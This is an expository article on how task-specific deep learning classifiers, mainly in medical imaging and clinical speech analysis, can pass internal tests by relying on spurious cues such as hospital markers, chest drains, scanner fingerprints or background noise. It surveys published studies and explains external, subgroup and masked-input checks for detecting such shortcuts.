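# Checking task-specific deep learning systems for spurious correlations before deployment

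## How a classifier can pass its test for the wrong reason

A task-specific deep learning system is a neural network trained for one job, such as detecting pneumonia on chest X-rays or separating genuine voice recordings from synthetic ones. Most of these systems are classifiers, which take an input and return a label or a score for a label. Before deployment, developers measure how often the system correctly labels examples it was not trained on. They usually treat high accuracy on this test as the main evidence that the system works.

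A classifier's test score can be misleading. Suppose the ill and healthy patients in a collection of X-rays also differ in something unrelated to illness, such as the machine used. A network can then score well by recognizing which machine took each X-ray, and it will fail wherever that difference is absent or reversed. Researchers have developed several checks that can expose this problem before deployment, many of them in medical imaging and voice analysis.

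### What training asks for

A deep neural network consists of layers of simple arithmetic operations whose results depend on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. An X-ray classifier takes the brightness of each pixel as input and produces a score between 0 and 1. To train it, developers start with images that someone has labeled correctly. The network scores a small batch of them, and a formula called the loss converts the gap between scores and labels into a single number, which is larger when the scores are worse. An algorithm then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. This cycle repeats many thousands of times.

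Pathak, Gupta and Jain (2026), in *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models*, write the goal of this procedure in symbols. Training looks for the weights θ that minimise

E[L(f_θ(x), y)]

which is the average, over the training data, of the loss L between the network's output f_θ(x) for an input x and the correct label y. The expression contains inputs, labels and weights, and nothing about lungs. If some part of the input, call it z, predicts the label in the training data about as well as the whole input does, then a network that computes its answer from z alone also reaches a low loss. Training has no ground for rejecting it.

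The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) gives an example using photographs of birds. The network receives pictures labelled "landbird" or "waterbird", but no definition of a waterbird. Since most waterbirds in the pictures have water behind them, the network can label most of them correctly from the background alone. The survey also discusses why networks so often rely on such a cue when the intended one is present too. One reason is that training tends to find whatever is easiest to learn. Another is that the intended cue can be noisier. A printed letter in the corner of an X-ray looks much the same every time, while disease varies from patient to patient, so the letter can be the more dependable predictor within that dataset.

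### The vocabulary

A spurious correlation is a link between a cue and the label that comes from how people collected the data and may not hold elsewhere. It is often produced by a confounder, a factor such as hospital or symptoms that is tied to both the input and the label. For example, if one hospital treats sicker patients and also owns an unusual scanner, the hospital affects both how the images look and how many of them show disease. A shortcut is a spurious correlation that a trained model relies on for its answers. A model may ignore many of the spurious correlations in a dataset, so finding one in the data does not show that the model has a shortcut.

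*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* notes that machine-learning papers often write "confounder" when they mean a shortcut, and recommends keeping the word for its causal sense. The survey also defines spurious correlations somewhat more broadly than the definition above. It includes correlations that hold in the world at large, such as waterbirds spending more time near water, whenever the developers want the model to judge by something else.

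Another name for a shortcut comes from Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that appeared to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst reported in *Clever Hans* that the horse tapped the number on a card correctly in 98% of trials when the questioner knew the number, and in 8% when nobody present did. He traced the difference to a slight upward jerk of the head that questioners made unintentionally when the horse reached the right count.

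Machine-learning researchers named the "Clever Hans effect" after the horse, and those working in separate areas of the field described related failures as "dataset bias", "anti-causal learning" and "learning under covariate shift". *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) grouped these failures under the heading "shortcut learning" and argued that they were symptoms of one problem. It defined shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. Its examples included a pneumonia detector that had learned to recognise which hospital a scan came from.

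### What an ordinary test measures

Developers normally split their collected data at random into a training set, from which the network learns, and a test set, which they hold back until the end. Testing on images the network hasn't seen guards against one that has merely memorised its training examples. But a random split leaves both sets with the same patterns from how the data was collected. If a particular scanner is correlated with disease in the training set, it is also correlated with disease in the test set.

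An internal test uses held-out data from the same source as the training data, while an external test uses data from a source that played no part in training, such as another hospital. Many papers call either one "validation". Tejani and Klontzas (2024), in *Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)*, discourage that word as ambiguous and ask researchers to write "internal testing" and "external testing" instead.

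Results come as accuracy, the share of correct labels, or as AUC (area under the curve). AUC is the chance that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, with ties counting half. An AUC of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is guessing, and a value well below 0.5 means the model ranks cases backwards more often than not. AUC is convenient because it doesn't require deciding first how high a score must be to count as a "yes". But like accuracy, it depends on which cases are in the test, so it doesn't protect against shortcuts.

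In a small demonstration, Geirhos and colleagues trained a simple three-layer network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve the task: judging by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller). All of them pass an internal test, so passing cannot show which rule the network learned or rule out a shortcut. When the researchers moved the objects around, performance dropped to the level of guessing, which showed that the network had been using position. A convolutional network, the kind common in image work, could not have taken this particular shortcut, so the demonstration is little evidence of how often shortcuts arise in practice.

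Domain shift, a change in the inputs between training and use, can lower a model's accuracy on new data even if the model hasn't learned a shortcut. For example, a model that uses the relevant part of the lung may still do worse on images from a scanner with lower contrast.

### An invented example with a marker

In this invented example, a hospital collects X-rays of equal numbers of diseased and healthy patients. Because of hospital routine, a small marker appears on 90% of the diseased images and 10% of the healthy ones. An internal test compares two models on 1,000 images. The marker model labels an image "diseased" when, and only when, the marker is present. The disease model detects the disease itself, with 80% accuracy for both diseased and healthy patients, with or without the marker.

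| Group in the internal test | Images | Marker model correct | Disease model correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diseased, with marker | 450 | 450 | 360 |
| Diseased, without marker | 50 | 0 | 40 |
| Healthy, with marker | 50 | 0 | 40 |
| Healthy, without marker | 450 | 450 | 360 |
| All images | 1,000 | 900 (90%) | 800 (80%) |

A developer who compares the two totals will choose the marker model. But that model is wrong on every diseased image without a marker and every healthy image with one. The total doesn't reveal these failures because both groups are small.

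A second hospital then tests both models on 1,000 images, again half of them diseased. The marker is on half of the diseased images and half of the healthy ones, so each of the four groups has 250 images. The marker model gets every image right in two groups and every image wrong in the other two, so it scores 50%, the same as chance. The disease model still scores 80%, provided that the images are otherwise like those from the first hospital.

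A larger internal test would not by itself have given a warning. With 1,000 images, chance alone can move a score of 90% by about two percentage points either way. With 100,000 images from the same hospital, the margin shrinks to about a fifth of a point, and the marker model still scores 90%. The extra images give a more exact measurement of performance at a hospital with this marker habit. The larger test includes 5,000 diseased images without a marker, and the model fails on all of them, but nobody will notice unless somebody counts that group separately.

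Real networks can combine cues, but access to both would not make a network safe here. A marker multiplies the odds of disease by nine (90% against 10%), while a positive reading of the disease itself multiplies them by four (80% against 20%). If the reading's errors are independent of the marker, the marker outweighs the reading whenever the two disagree. The most accurate classifier using both cues would therefore give the same answer as the marker alone on every image. The reading would change only how confident each answer is. That raises the AUC from 0.90 to about 0.95, so the network would score higher but still miss every diseased patient without a marker.

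D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call this a structural failure, meaning that the best attainable internal score requires the spurious cue. They distinguish it from underspecification, in which many different models reach the same internal score but only some use the intended cue. The marker example becomes a case of underspecification if a model can also reach 90% accuracy from signs of the disease itself. Either rule then scores 90%, and which one the network learns depends on chance details of training. D'Amour and colleagues trained networks that differed only in such details, such as the random numbers that set the starting weights. In image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records, networks with equivalent internal scores performed differently on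 tests of specific behaviours. Repeating the training and obtaining the same score therefore does not show that the new network works in the same way.

### The same pattern in real images

Doctors insert a tube called a chest drain to treat a collapsed lung, so a drain on an X-ray is a sign that somebody has already made the diagnosis. Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, assembled training images in which 75% of the collapsed-lung cases had a drain, compared with 25% of the other images. They then tested a standard image network on two sets of cases, one where the presence or absence of a drain pointed to the right answer and one where it pointed to the wrong answer. The average AUC over ten training runs was 0.995 on the first set and 0.23 on the second. Given a collapsed lung without a drain and an unaffected lung with one, the network scored the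 unaffected lung as more likely to be collapsed about three times in four.

The test set held only 100 images. Kina and Petersen used a second network to find drains and kept only the images it classified with high confidence, which probably made the drain easier to learn than it would be in ordinary data. On another collection, with drain annotations from earlier research, the gap was smaller but still large, at 0.99 against 0.50.

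The problem persisted in newer and larger models. Kina and Petersen also tried two medical foundation models, networks that other groups had already trained on broad collections of images, and trained only a small final classifier on top of each. AUC was about 0.9 where the drain helped classification, but 0.57 and 0.64 where it was misleading. Pretraining gives a network a richer description of the image, which can include the drain.

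How much a network relies on a spurious feature also depends on the strength of the correlation. Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, pasted an artificial microscope-lens artifact into a rising share of melanoma photographs, from none to 90%, and trained a separate network at each step. The networks relied more on the artifact as it became more frequent. A spurious correlation can therefore produce a partial shortcut, where the model loses some accuracy in use but still does better than guessing, which makes the problem harder to notice.

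It is less clear what happens to the intended cue inside a network that has taken a shortcut. Kina and Petersen adjusted their first network's scores separately for images with and without drains, without changing the network, and AUC on the misleading cases rose from 0.23 to 0.73. The network had evidently kept information about the lung, but this repair requires knowing whether each new image shows a drain. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, found more lasting damage. In one experiment, they blended digits that matched the correct class into the corners of ordinary photographs. Across their experiments, early layers contributed to the damage mostly by picking up the spurious cue, and deeper layers by losing features that would have been useful on clean images. Their spurious cues matched the label in at least 15 of every 16 training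 images, compared with three in four for the drains, which may explain some of the difference. They also found that no single part of the network held the shortcut, so an inspector cannot count on finding it in one place and removing it.

### Why quality control needs more than a score

A test score measures how often a model is right on data like the test data. Whoever buys or approves the model needs to know whether it will be right on future patients or callers. The score is a reliable guide to that only if every cue the model relies on stays linked to the label. In medicine, these links can break in many ways. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) lists scanner artifacts, imaging protocols, demographic imbalances and hospital workflows as sources of shortcuts. It also notes that the EU AI Act, World Health Organization guidelines and US Food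 and Drug Administration oversight all stress robustness, which an internal score does not measure.

Choosing the model with the highest score can mean choosing one that relies on a shortcut, as the marker example shows. Rane and colleagues illustrate this with a schematic pair of models in which the more accurate one depends on a scanner setting. They argue that developers should screen models for shortcuts before deployment.

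Common practice falls well short of that, often omitting even an external test, the most familiar step beyond the internal score. Of 34 imaging studies in *A systematic review of artificial intelligence in radiotherapy associated cardiovascular toxicity*, 11 included one. *Artificial Intelligence for Radiographic Diagnosis of Peri-Implantitis*, a review of systems that look for disease around dental implants, found none in the studies it covered. Both reviews concern narrow specialties, and a missing external test does not mean a model has a shortcut.

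In *Detecting and Mitigating the Clever Hans Effect in Medical Imaging*, Vásquez-Venegas, Wu and colleagues present a scoping review, which maps the existing research on a topic. It covered 173 papers published between 2010 and 2024. They analysed 37 of these in detail and sorted them into methods for detecting shortcuts and methods for reducing them. Although such methods are available, the review concluded that most current machine-learning studies in medical imaging neither report shortcut learning nor test for it. A hospital that reads such a study learns how well the model scored, but can't tell whether the model was detecting the disease or something that accompanied it in the data.

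## Pneumonia X-rays from three hospitals: testing at an outside site

In the invented example, testing at the second hospital revealed that the model relied on the marker, because the marker had no link to disease there. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, ran this kind of external test on real X-rays. As far as they knew, nobody had done this before for deep learning in radiology. They used 158,323 frontal chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH) in Maryland, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and a patient-care network in Indiana.

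| Source | X-rays | Patients | X-rays labelled pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 112,120 | 30,805 | 1.2% |
| Mount Sinai | 42,396 | 12,904 | 34.2% |
| Indiana | 3,807 | 3,683 | 1.0% |

The rates differ so much partly because the hospitals imaged different kinds of patients. Most of the Mount Sinai images came from portable machines, which staff use for inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, while all the Indiana patients were outpatients. The labels also differed. Software extracted them from radiologists' written reports at NIH and Mount Sinai, and the Mount Sinai software labeled an image as pneumonia even when the radiologist had only raised the possibility.

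Zech and colleagues trained three convolutional networks of the same kind, one on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images, and one on both. They used the Indiana images only for testing. The table gives the AUC of each network on each test set.

| Training data | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
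| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

A developer who trained a network on both hospitals would normally report its score on the two combined, 0.931. The same network scored only 0.815 at Indiana. It also scored much lower on each training hospital separately, about the same as the networks trained on one hospital alone. Adding the second hospital's data had hardly changed the network's ability to pick out the pneumonia patients within either hospital.

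### How pooling raises AUC

AUC measures how often a model scores an image with pneumonia above one without it. In a pooled test set, the two images can come from different hospitals. The published figures imply that about 92% of the pooled images with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and about 80% of those without it came from NIH. The pneumonia image is therefore from Mount Sinai and the other from NIH in about 73.6% of pairs. Both images come from the same hospital in 24.8% of pairs, and in the other 1.6% the pneumonia image is from NIH and the other is from Mount Sinai.

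A rule that ignores the image and scores every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient correctly ranks the pairs in which the pneumonia patient is from Mount Sinai and the other patient is from NIH, which contributes 0.736 to its AUC. It ranks the pairs with the hospitals reversed incorrectly, and it ties on same-hospital pairs, which earn half credit and contribute 0.124. Its AUC is therefore 0.86. Zech and colleagues added this rule after outside reviewers had read their analysis, and measured an AUC of 0.861.

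Running the same arithmetic backwards gives the jointly trained network's accuracy on mixed pairs. Its separate scores at the two hospitals imply it ordered about 79% of same-hospital pairs correctly, so it must have ordered about 98% of the mixed pairs correctly to reach 0.931 overall.

Some of that success may not come from learning the two hospitals' disease rates. The network trained only on Mount Sinai images could not have learned that NIH patients rarely have pneumonia, yet it scored 0.862 on the pooled set, which means it ranked about 89% of mixed pairs correctly. Mount Sinai's pneumonia patients may have been sicker and so easier to tell from NIH patients without pneumonia. Or the network may have given high scores to anything that looked like a portable X-ray. Training on both hospitals raised the figure to 98% with almost no gain inside either hospital, as one would expect if the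 network had begun to use which hospital an image came from.

A confounder-only baseline like this one is easy to compute because it needs only a list of labels and hospitals. It replaces 0.5 as the score to beat. But it covers only recorded confounders, and a high baseline shows how well a network could score using them alone, not whether this network relied on them.

### Two checks on the hospital cue

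The network can use the hospital as a cue only if the image contains signs of where it was taken. Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to identify the source of each X-ray, and it was right for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right. Covering the corners would not have helped much, because when the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

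The same problem can arise within a single hospital. Another network distinguished Mount Sinai's inpatient X-rays from its emergency department X-rays without error in 6,254 test images, and pneumonia was more common among the inpatients (41.1% against 32.8%). The researchers noticed only when they looked through the images afterwards that the two departments used machines from different manufacturers and that the emergency department's images had inverted colours.

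The other check came closest to a controlled experiment. The researchers assembled five sets of 20,000 patients, each with half its patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. The sets differed only in how the pneumonia cases were split between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate at NIH / Mount Sinai | AUC at the two training hospitals | AUC at Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
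| 9% / 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The internal score rose whichever hospital had the extra cases, so more obvious pneumonia at Mount Sinai cannot be the whole explanation. The score at Indiana did not rise. These results are better evidence of a shortcut than the original fall from 0.931 to 0.815, because the five sets drew on the same patients, machines and labelling methods.

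### Reading the Indiana result

Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so the scores there are imprecise. The jointly trained network's 95% confidence interval at Indiana runs from 0.745 to 0.885, which excludes its internal score of 0.931. For the network trained at NIH, the interval runs from 0.644 to 0.807. Its internal score was 0.750, so the data are compatible with either a loss of about 0.1 or a small gain. In the experiment with five sets, the Indiana intervals for the balanced set (0.645 to 0.819) and the most unbalanced one (0.552 to 0.730) overlap. The internal gain clearly did not carry over to Indiana, but it is less certain that the shortcut made the networks perform worse there than they otherwise would have.

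The fall to 0.815 mostly shows that 0.931 was too high, not that the network lost skill. Its Indiana score was the best of the three networks and slightly above what it achieved within Mount Sinai. Indiana supplied no mixed pairs, so knowing the hospital was of no use there. Scoring the two training hospitals separately, a simple subgroup test, would have revealed the same problem without outside data.

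### Other reasons for a change in score

Domain shift can also cause a drop in performance. *Assessing the generalisation of artificial intelligence across mammography manufacturers* found that networks for estimating breast density did significantly worse on images from manufacturers absent from their training data. Differences in image processing could explain that without any shortcut. Indiana's patients and labels differed from those of the training hospitals, and the drop alone isn't enough to separate the effects of these differences from those of a shortcut. Separating them requires an intervention test, which changes only the suspected cue in the input.

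A good score at an outside site does not rule out a problem either. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two networks on NIH images and tested them at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi. The convolutional network's AUC, averaged over the findings each pair of sites shared, fell from 0.857 at NIH to 0.824 at Stanford but rose from 0.829 at NIH to 0.893 in Hanoi. The Hanoi labels came from the consensus of five radiologists and probably had fewer errors than NIH's, which software had extracted from reports. With better labels at the outside site, a network could lose accuracy to a shortcut there and still appear to improve.

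A serious failure also did not show up in the AUC. A network flags a patient when its score reaches a chosen cut-off, and Chapagai and colleagues kept the cut-offs they had set on NIH data. At Stanford, the convolutional network flagged 0.8% of patients with edema (fluid in the lungs), down from 42.4%, although its AUC for edema stayed above 0.82. It still ranked patients with edema above those without it fairly well, but almost none of the patients with edema scored high enough to be flagged.

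The size of the drop varies widely between studies. Ong Ly, Unnikrishnan and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization*, used 13 datasets of X-rays, CT scans, heart tracings, lung sounds and hospital notes, and found an average AUC of 0.87 internally and 0.68 externally. *Machine Learning for Parkinson’s Disease Biomarkers*, a review, lists one speech model that fell from 0.98 to 0.78 and several models for brain scans and brain-wave recordings that lost little or nothing. Published results may also make the field look better than it is. *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* found external tests in only 18.8% of studies and suggested that groups with stronger methods may be more inclined to run them.

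Some very large drops in external scores also call for caution. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, trained seven kinds of network on each of four public X-ray collections and tested them on the others. Of the seven trained on images from a Boston hospital, five scored between 0.49 and 0.52 on Stanford's collection, no better than guessing. Ong Ly and colleagues had obtained 0.73 between the same two collections, though for a somewhat different list of findings. Two networks trained on Stanford images had similar internal scores, 0.82 and 0.83, but scored 0.88 and 0.54 on a Spanish collection. Rafferty and Rajan trained each network only once per collection, so chance in training may account for part of that gap. D'Amour and colleagues called this pattern, in which networks with similar internal scores perform differently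 on outside data, underspecification. It means that an external result applies only to the trained network that was tested, not to its next version.

Developers without outside data can try the estimate that Ong Ly and colleagues proposed. They train a second network on images whose pixels they have shuffled at random, which destroys all anatomy but keeps the overall mix of light and dark. Anything this network scores above 0.5 they attribute to the way the data were collected, and they subtract it from the ordinary score:

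estimated external AUC = internal AUC − shuffled AUC + 0.5

For the Boston images this gives 0.85 − 0.63 + 0.5 = 0.72, close to the 0.73 measured at Stanford. The estimate was more accurate than the plain internal score in 8 of 11 comparisons, but it was far too low for heart tracings, at 0.52 against a measured 0.70. The method assumes that the mix of light and dark is unrelated to disease, which is doubtful for conditions that make the lungs look whiter on an X-ray.

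An outside dataset must also be new to the model, which can be hard to confirm for pretrained networks. *Beyond Benchmark Scores* (2026), an audit of tuberculosis screening models, could not use one Vietnamese collection as an external test for a foundation model because the model's developers had already used it. For other models in the audit, the records did not show whether the data was new.

### When the outside site shares the cue

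An external test exposes a shortcut only if the link between the cue and the disease is weaker or absent at the new site. Some links hold almost everywhere because they come from ordinary medical practice. Zech and colleagues pointed to chest drains, which Kina and Petersen later tested. A network that detects drains could do well at many hospitals and still miss patients who arrive in an emergency department before anyone has treated them.

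*Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (Oh and Jin, 2026) explains why testing at more sites of the same kind doesn't help. Suppose one model detects disease and another detects how staff position the patient, and the two features agree in every available dataset. Both models then give the same answers, and so get the same test results, on all of that data. Testing at another hospital can expose the second model only if the two features disagree there.

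The two models would make different predictions for a sick patient positioned like a healthy one. If ordinary collection never yields such a patient, researchers have to edit an image or find a ward that positions everyone alike, and both require them to suspect positioning first. In practice, positioning rarely matches illness perfectly, so a large enough dataset will usually contain a few of these patients, but an average over all patients can hide the results for them. The best outside site is therefore one where the suspected cue is related to illness differently, which may not be the farthest site or the one with the most images.

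### Recognising the machine

Later work confirmed that the source of a medical image is very hard to hide. In *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging*, Dack and Dai (2025) trained networks to identify which of four public collections an X-ray came from. They first gave the images the same size and file format, cropped them to the lungs and covered the top corners. Their best network still reached an average F1 score of 99.3%, a measure that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. It reached 99.0% when they blacked out everything except the heart, the lungs and the vessels next to them. Outlines of the organs alone gave 88.6%, possibly because the hospitals' patients differed in build or age.

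*Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining* (2026) reports that the site where a brain scan was taken can be identified from the raw image and from the output of an untrained network. Identifying the site therefore shows that the information is available, but does not show whether a diagnostic model relies on it.

Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026), in *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, tested both parts of the question. Photoacoustic imaging sends pulses of light into the body and records the ultrasound that tissue gives off as it absorbs them. The researchers examined four machines of the same model and found differences in noise, laser energy and sensor wear. Their human data were images of 295 people's calves from two of the machines. About half the people had peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries that supply the legs. Even after five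 correction steps designed to remove the differences, a network identified the machine with an AUC of 1.0. It still scored 0.98 on patches of tissue 3 millimetres across.

They then trained disease classifiers on sets of 96 people, always with 48 per machine and 48 patients, and varied only how strongly machine and disease were correlated. They measured this with the phi coefficient, φ, which is 0 when the two are unrelated and 1 or −1 when each machine has only patients or only healthy people. At φ = 0.5, three-quarters of the patients come from one machine and three-quarters of the healthy people from the other. Classifiers trained on data that linked machine and disease did well when the test set had the same pattern, but their AUC fell steadily as the pattern weakened and reversed. Bias was already measurable at φ = 0.25, where 30 patients come from one machine and 18 from the other.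 The AUC of classifiers trained on balanced data stayed steady at every setting.

The researchers did not need a new test set for each setting. With equal numbers from each machine and equal numbers of patients and healthy people, the share of patients that a classifier catches is

(1 + φ)/2 × s₁ + (1 − φ)/2 × s₂

where s₁ and s₂ are the shares it catches on each machine. If a classifier catches 90% on the first machine and 50% on the second, it will catch 80% overall when φ is 0.5 and 60% when φ is −0.5. A developer can use this to estimate what an outside site with a different mix would find, as long as performance on each machine stays the same.

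The balanced classifiers also help with the question that site recognition leaves open. Their early layers still carried information about the machine, but their error rates did not differ noticeably between the two machines. The machine's signature caused harm when the training data made it useful for predicting the disease. How easily that happens probably depends on the task. Here the machine was very easy to recognise and the disease was hard to detect, with an AUC of about 0.77, so a classifier was unusually likely to learn the shortcut. The disease images also came from one hospital, whose two machines were slightly different versions of the same machine model, so identical machines might be harder to tell apart.

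The risk remains even with a single machine. Bender and colleagues note that sensors wear out and software changes, so if a study scans its patients first and its healthy volunteers later, the diagnosis can correlate with the machine's age.

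## Illness detected from silence: testing with the speech removed

An external test needs a second dataset in which the suspected cue has a different link to the illness, and developers often don't have one. For a masked-input test, they can use the data they already have. They remove the part of each input that should carry the answer, then measure how well a model classifies what is left. If a model can pick out people with Alzheimer's disease from recordings in which nobody is speaking, something other than the words and voices must distinguish the two groups.

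### How the test works on audio

Researchers must locate the speech before they can remove it. Some collections include transcripts that give the start and end of each utterance. For others, researchers use a voice activity detector, a program that divides a recording into slices a few hundredths of a second long and estimates how likely each slice is to contain speech. They delete every slice whose estimate is above a chosen threshold, join the remaining pieces into one recording and label it with the speaker's diagnosis. They then train a new model on the remaining audio and test it on remaining audio from other speakers, because the model could otherwise recognise speakers from the training data.

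The silence score means little unless compared with the same method's score on the full recordings and the score a model would get by always giving the most common answer. If it is close to the first and well above the second, the background contains a lot of information about the diagnosis, though a model trained on full recordings may not use it.

A high threshold for detecting speech can also distort the result, because it leaves faint or slurred speech in the "silence". Patients with a speech disorder may produce more of this speech than healthy speakers, in which case the "silence" still contains symptoms.

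### Silence in the Pitt corpus

The Pitt corpus is the most widely used English dataset for detecting Alzheimer's disease from speech. In its recordings, patients and healthy volunteers describe the same drawing, sometimes with prompts from an interviewer. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer’s Disease through Speech*, took one recording per person and extracted the silences using the transcripts. They then fine-tuned wav2vec 2.0, a network pretrained on unlabelled speech. They did the same with a Mandarin dataset and with ADReSS and ADReSSo, two sets of Pitt recordings that the organisers of research competitions had cleaned of noise and evened out in volume.

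| Recordings | Full recording | Participant's speech only | Silence only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitt, original | 97.2% | 90.3% | 98.9% |
| Pitt, after noise removal | 82.0% | 77.4% | 63.1% |
| Mandarin | 81.0% | 73.5% | 57.3% |
| ADReSS | 80.7% | – | 56.7% |
| ADReSSo | 77.7% | – | 61.3% |

On the original recordings, the model was slightly more accurate when given only the silence than when given the full audio. Simpler classifiers using standard acoustic measurements also did well on the Pitt silences, scoring up to 87.6%, but scored no more than 55.5% on the Mandarin ones.

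For the second row, Liu and colleagues estimated the steady background noise at each frequency, suppressed sound below that level and evened out the volume. Accuracy on silence fell by 36 percentage points. The data came from 168 patients and 99 healthy people, so a model that always answered "Alzheimer's" would be right about 63% of the time. On the cleaned silences, the model did no better than guessing. The same processing hardly changed the Mandarin scores, so it probably did not simply destroy useful speech information.

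Another experiment by Liu and colleagues shows that a model trained on speech would pick up the background, which the silence scores alone do not show. They trained a model only on the participants' speech, then tested it on the interviewers' speech, labelling each clip with the diagnosis of the person being interviewed. The model was right 83.1% of the time on the Pitt corpus and 64.1% on the Mandarin data. The interviewers' voices could not reveal somebody else's Alzheimer's disease, so the model had probably learned something that both speakers' audio shared, such as room noise. Interviewers may also speak differently to patients, although there is little sign of that in the Mandarin result.

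Schu, Janbakhshi and Kodrasi (2022) had already found the same problem with dysarthria, a difficulty in controlling the muscles used for speech. In *On using the UA-Speech and TORGO databases*, they tested seven methods for detecting it. On TORGO, a small Canadian collection, five of the seven were at least 20 percentage points more accurate on the parts without speech than on the speech itself. One method was 71.1% accurate on the speech and 100% accurate on the parts without it. The patients' recordings had a lower ratio of speech to noise, which could reflect noisier rooms, quieter voices or both. The comparison somewhat favoured the non-speech parts, because each speaker supplied an average of 125 seconds of them and 76 seconds of speech.

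Later work on the Pitt corpus suggests that removing the noise can make models generalize less well to other recordings. In *Cleaner Speech, Weaker Generalization*, Sun, Chandra and colleagues (2026) trained models on original and cleaned versions of the recordings and tested them on the Lu corpus, a separate English collection that uses the same drawing. The model trained on the original, noisy recordings did best, with an average F1 score of 0.745 across the two classes. Cleaning the training and test recordings in the same way helped, but did not close the gap.

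Sun and colleagues' model had evidently learned something about speech, because a model that relied entirely on Pitt's background noise should have failed on the Lu corpus, unless that corpus had the same flaw. Sun and colleagues kept the weights of their pretrained speech network fixed, while Liu and colleagues adjusted theirs, which may have given the noise more influence in the earlier study. Cleaning can also remove details of the voice. The ranking of the versions is uncertain because the Lu corpus has only 56 recordings, but developers cannot assume that cleaning a dataset makes it safer.

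Sun and colleagues also point out that the Pitt corpus circulates in both an original and a noise-reduced version, and that papers often don't specify which one they used. A reader who sees an accuracy above 90% may not be able to tell whether the recordings still contained the background noise.

### Five clinical collections

In *All I Hear is Noise?*, Jouaiti and Ma (2026) looked for the same effect in five widely used speech collections. They gave a classifier the first second of each recording, the full recording, or only the parts that a voice activity detector marked as non-speech. They repeated each test after removing noise.

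The first second of a recording is useful because it often comes before the participant speaks. The detector or transcript showed no speech there in 85% of TORGO recordings and 84% of depression interviews. In Neurovoz, a Spanish collection for Parkinson's disease, the figure was only 10%, so using the first second is a poor way to exclude speech from that dataset.

They computed three sets of features for each input: 88 standard voice measurements, a larger set of 6,373, and the internal output of wav2vec 2.0. An ensemble of decision trees then classified the inputs. They trained on about 80% of the speakers in each collection and tested on the rest. The table gives the scores with wav2vec features as weighted F1, which averages the F1 scores of the classes in proportion to their size.

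| Collection and task | People | First second | Full recording | Silence | Silence after noise removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORGO, dysarthria | 15 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| Extended DAIC-WOZ, depression | 275 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Neurovoz, Parkinson's disease | 112 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| MDVR-KCL, Parkinson's disease | 37 | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| UCLASS, recording site | 128 | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.66 |

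Everyone recorded in UCLASS stutters, so Jouaiti and Ma had no diagnosis to predict. They predicted the recording site instead, and did slightly better from silence (0.89) than from the full audio. A recording site can therefore leave a recognisable trace in the data, as a hospital's X-ray machine can.

On MDVR-KCL, by contrast, the model did need the speech. The speakers read a passage and held a conversation over a smartphone. With wav2vec features, the score was 0.46 from the silences alone, about what guessing would produce, and 0.74 from the full recordings.

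### How high is a high score?

The depression result looks worrying, because silence scored as well as the full interview. But 209 of the 275 people in that collection are not depressed, and a model that always answered "not depressed" would already get a fairly high weighted F1. For each class,

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

where TP counts the people correctly placed in the class, FP those wrongly placed in it and FN those wrongly left out. The constant answer is right for all 209 people who are not depressed and wrong for the other 66:

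F1 (not depressed) = 2 × 209 / (2 × 209 + 66) ≈ 0.864

F1 (depressed) = 0

Weighted F1 = (209/275) × 0.864 + (66/275) × 0 ≈ 0.66

The reported scores on silence were 0.66 and 0.67 with the two sets of voice measurements and 0.74 with wav2vec. A model could get the first two scores without listening at all. The third is higher, but with about 55 people in the test set, a difference of 0.08 amounts to only a few people. Scores on the full interviews ranged from 0.66 to 0.75, so these classifiers had found little evidence of depression in the speech either. The similar scores on silence are therefore only weak evidence of a shortcut.

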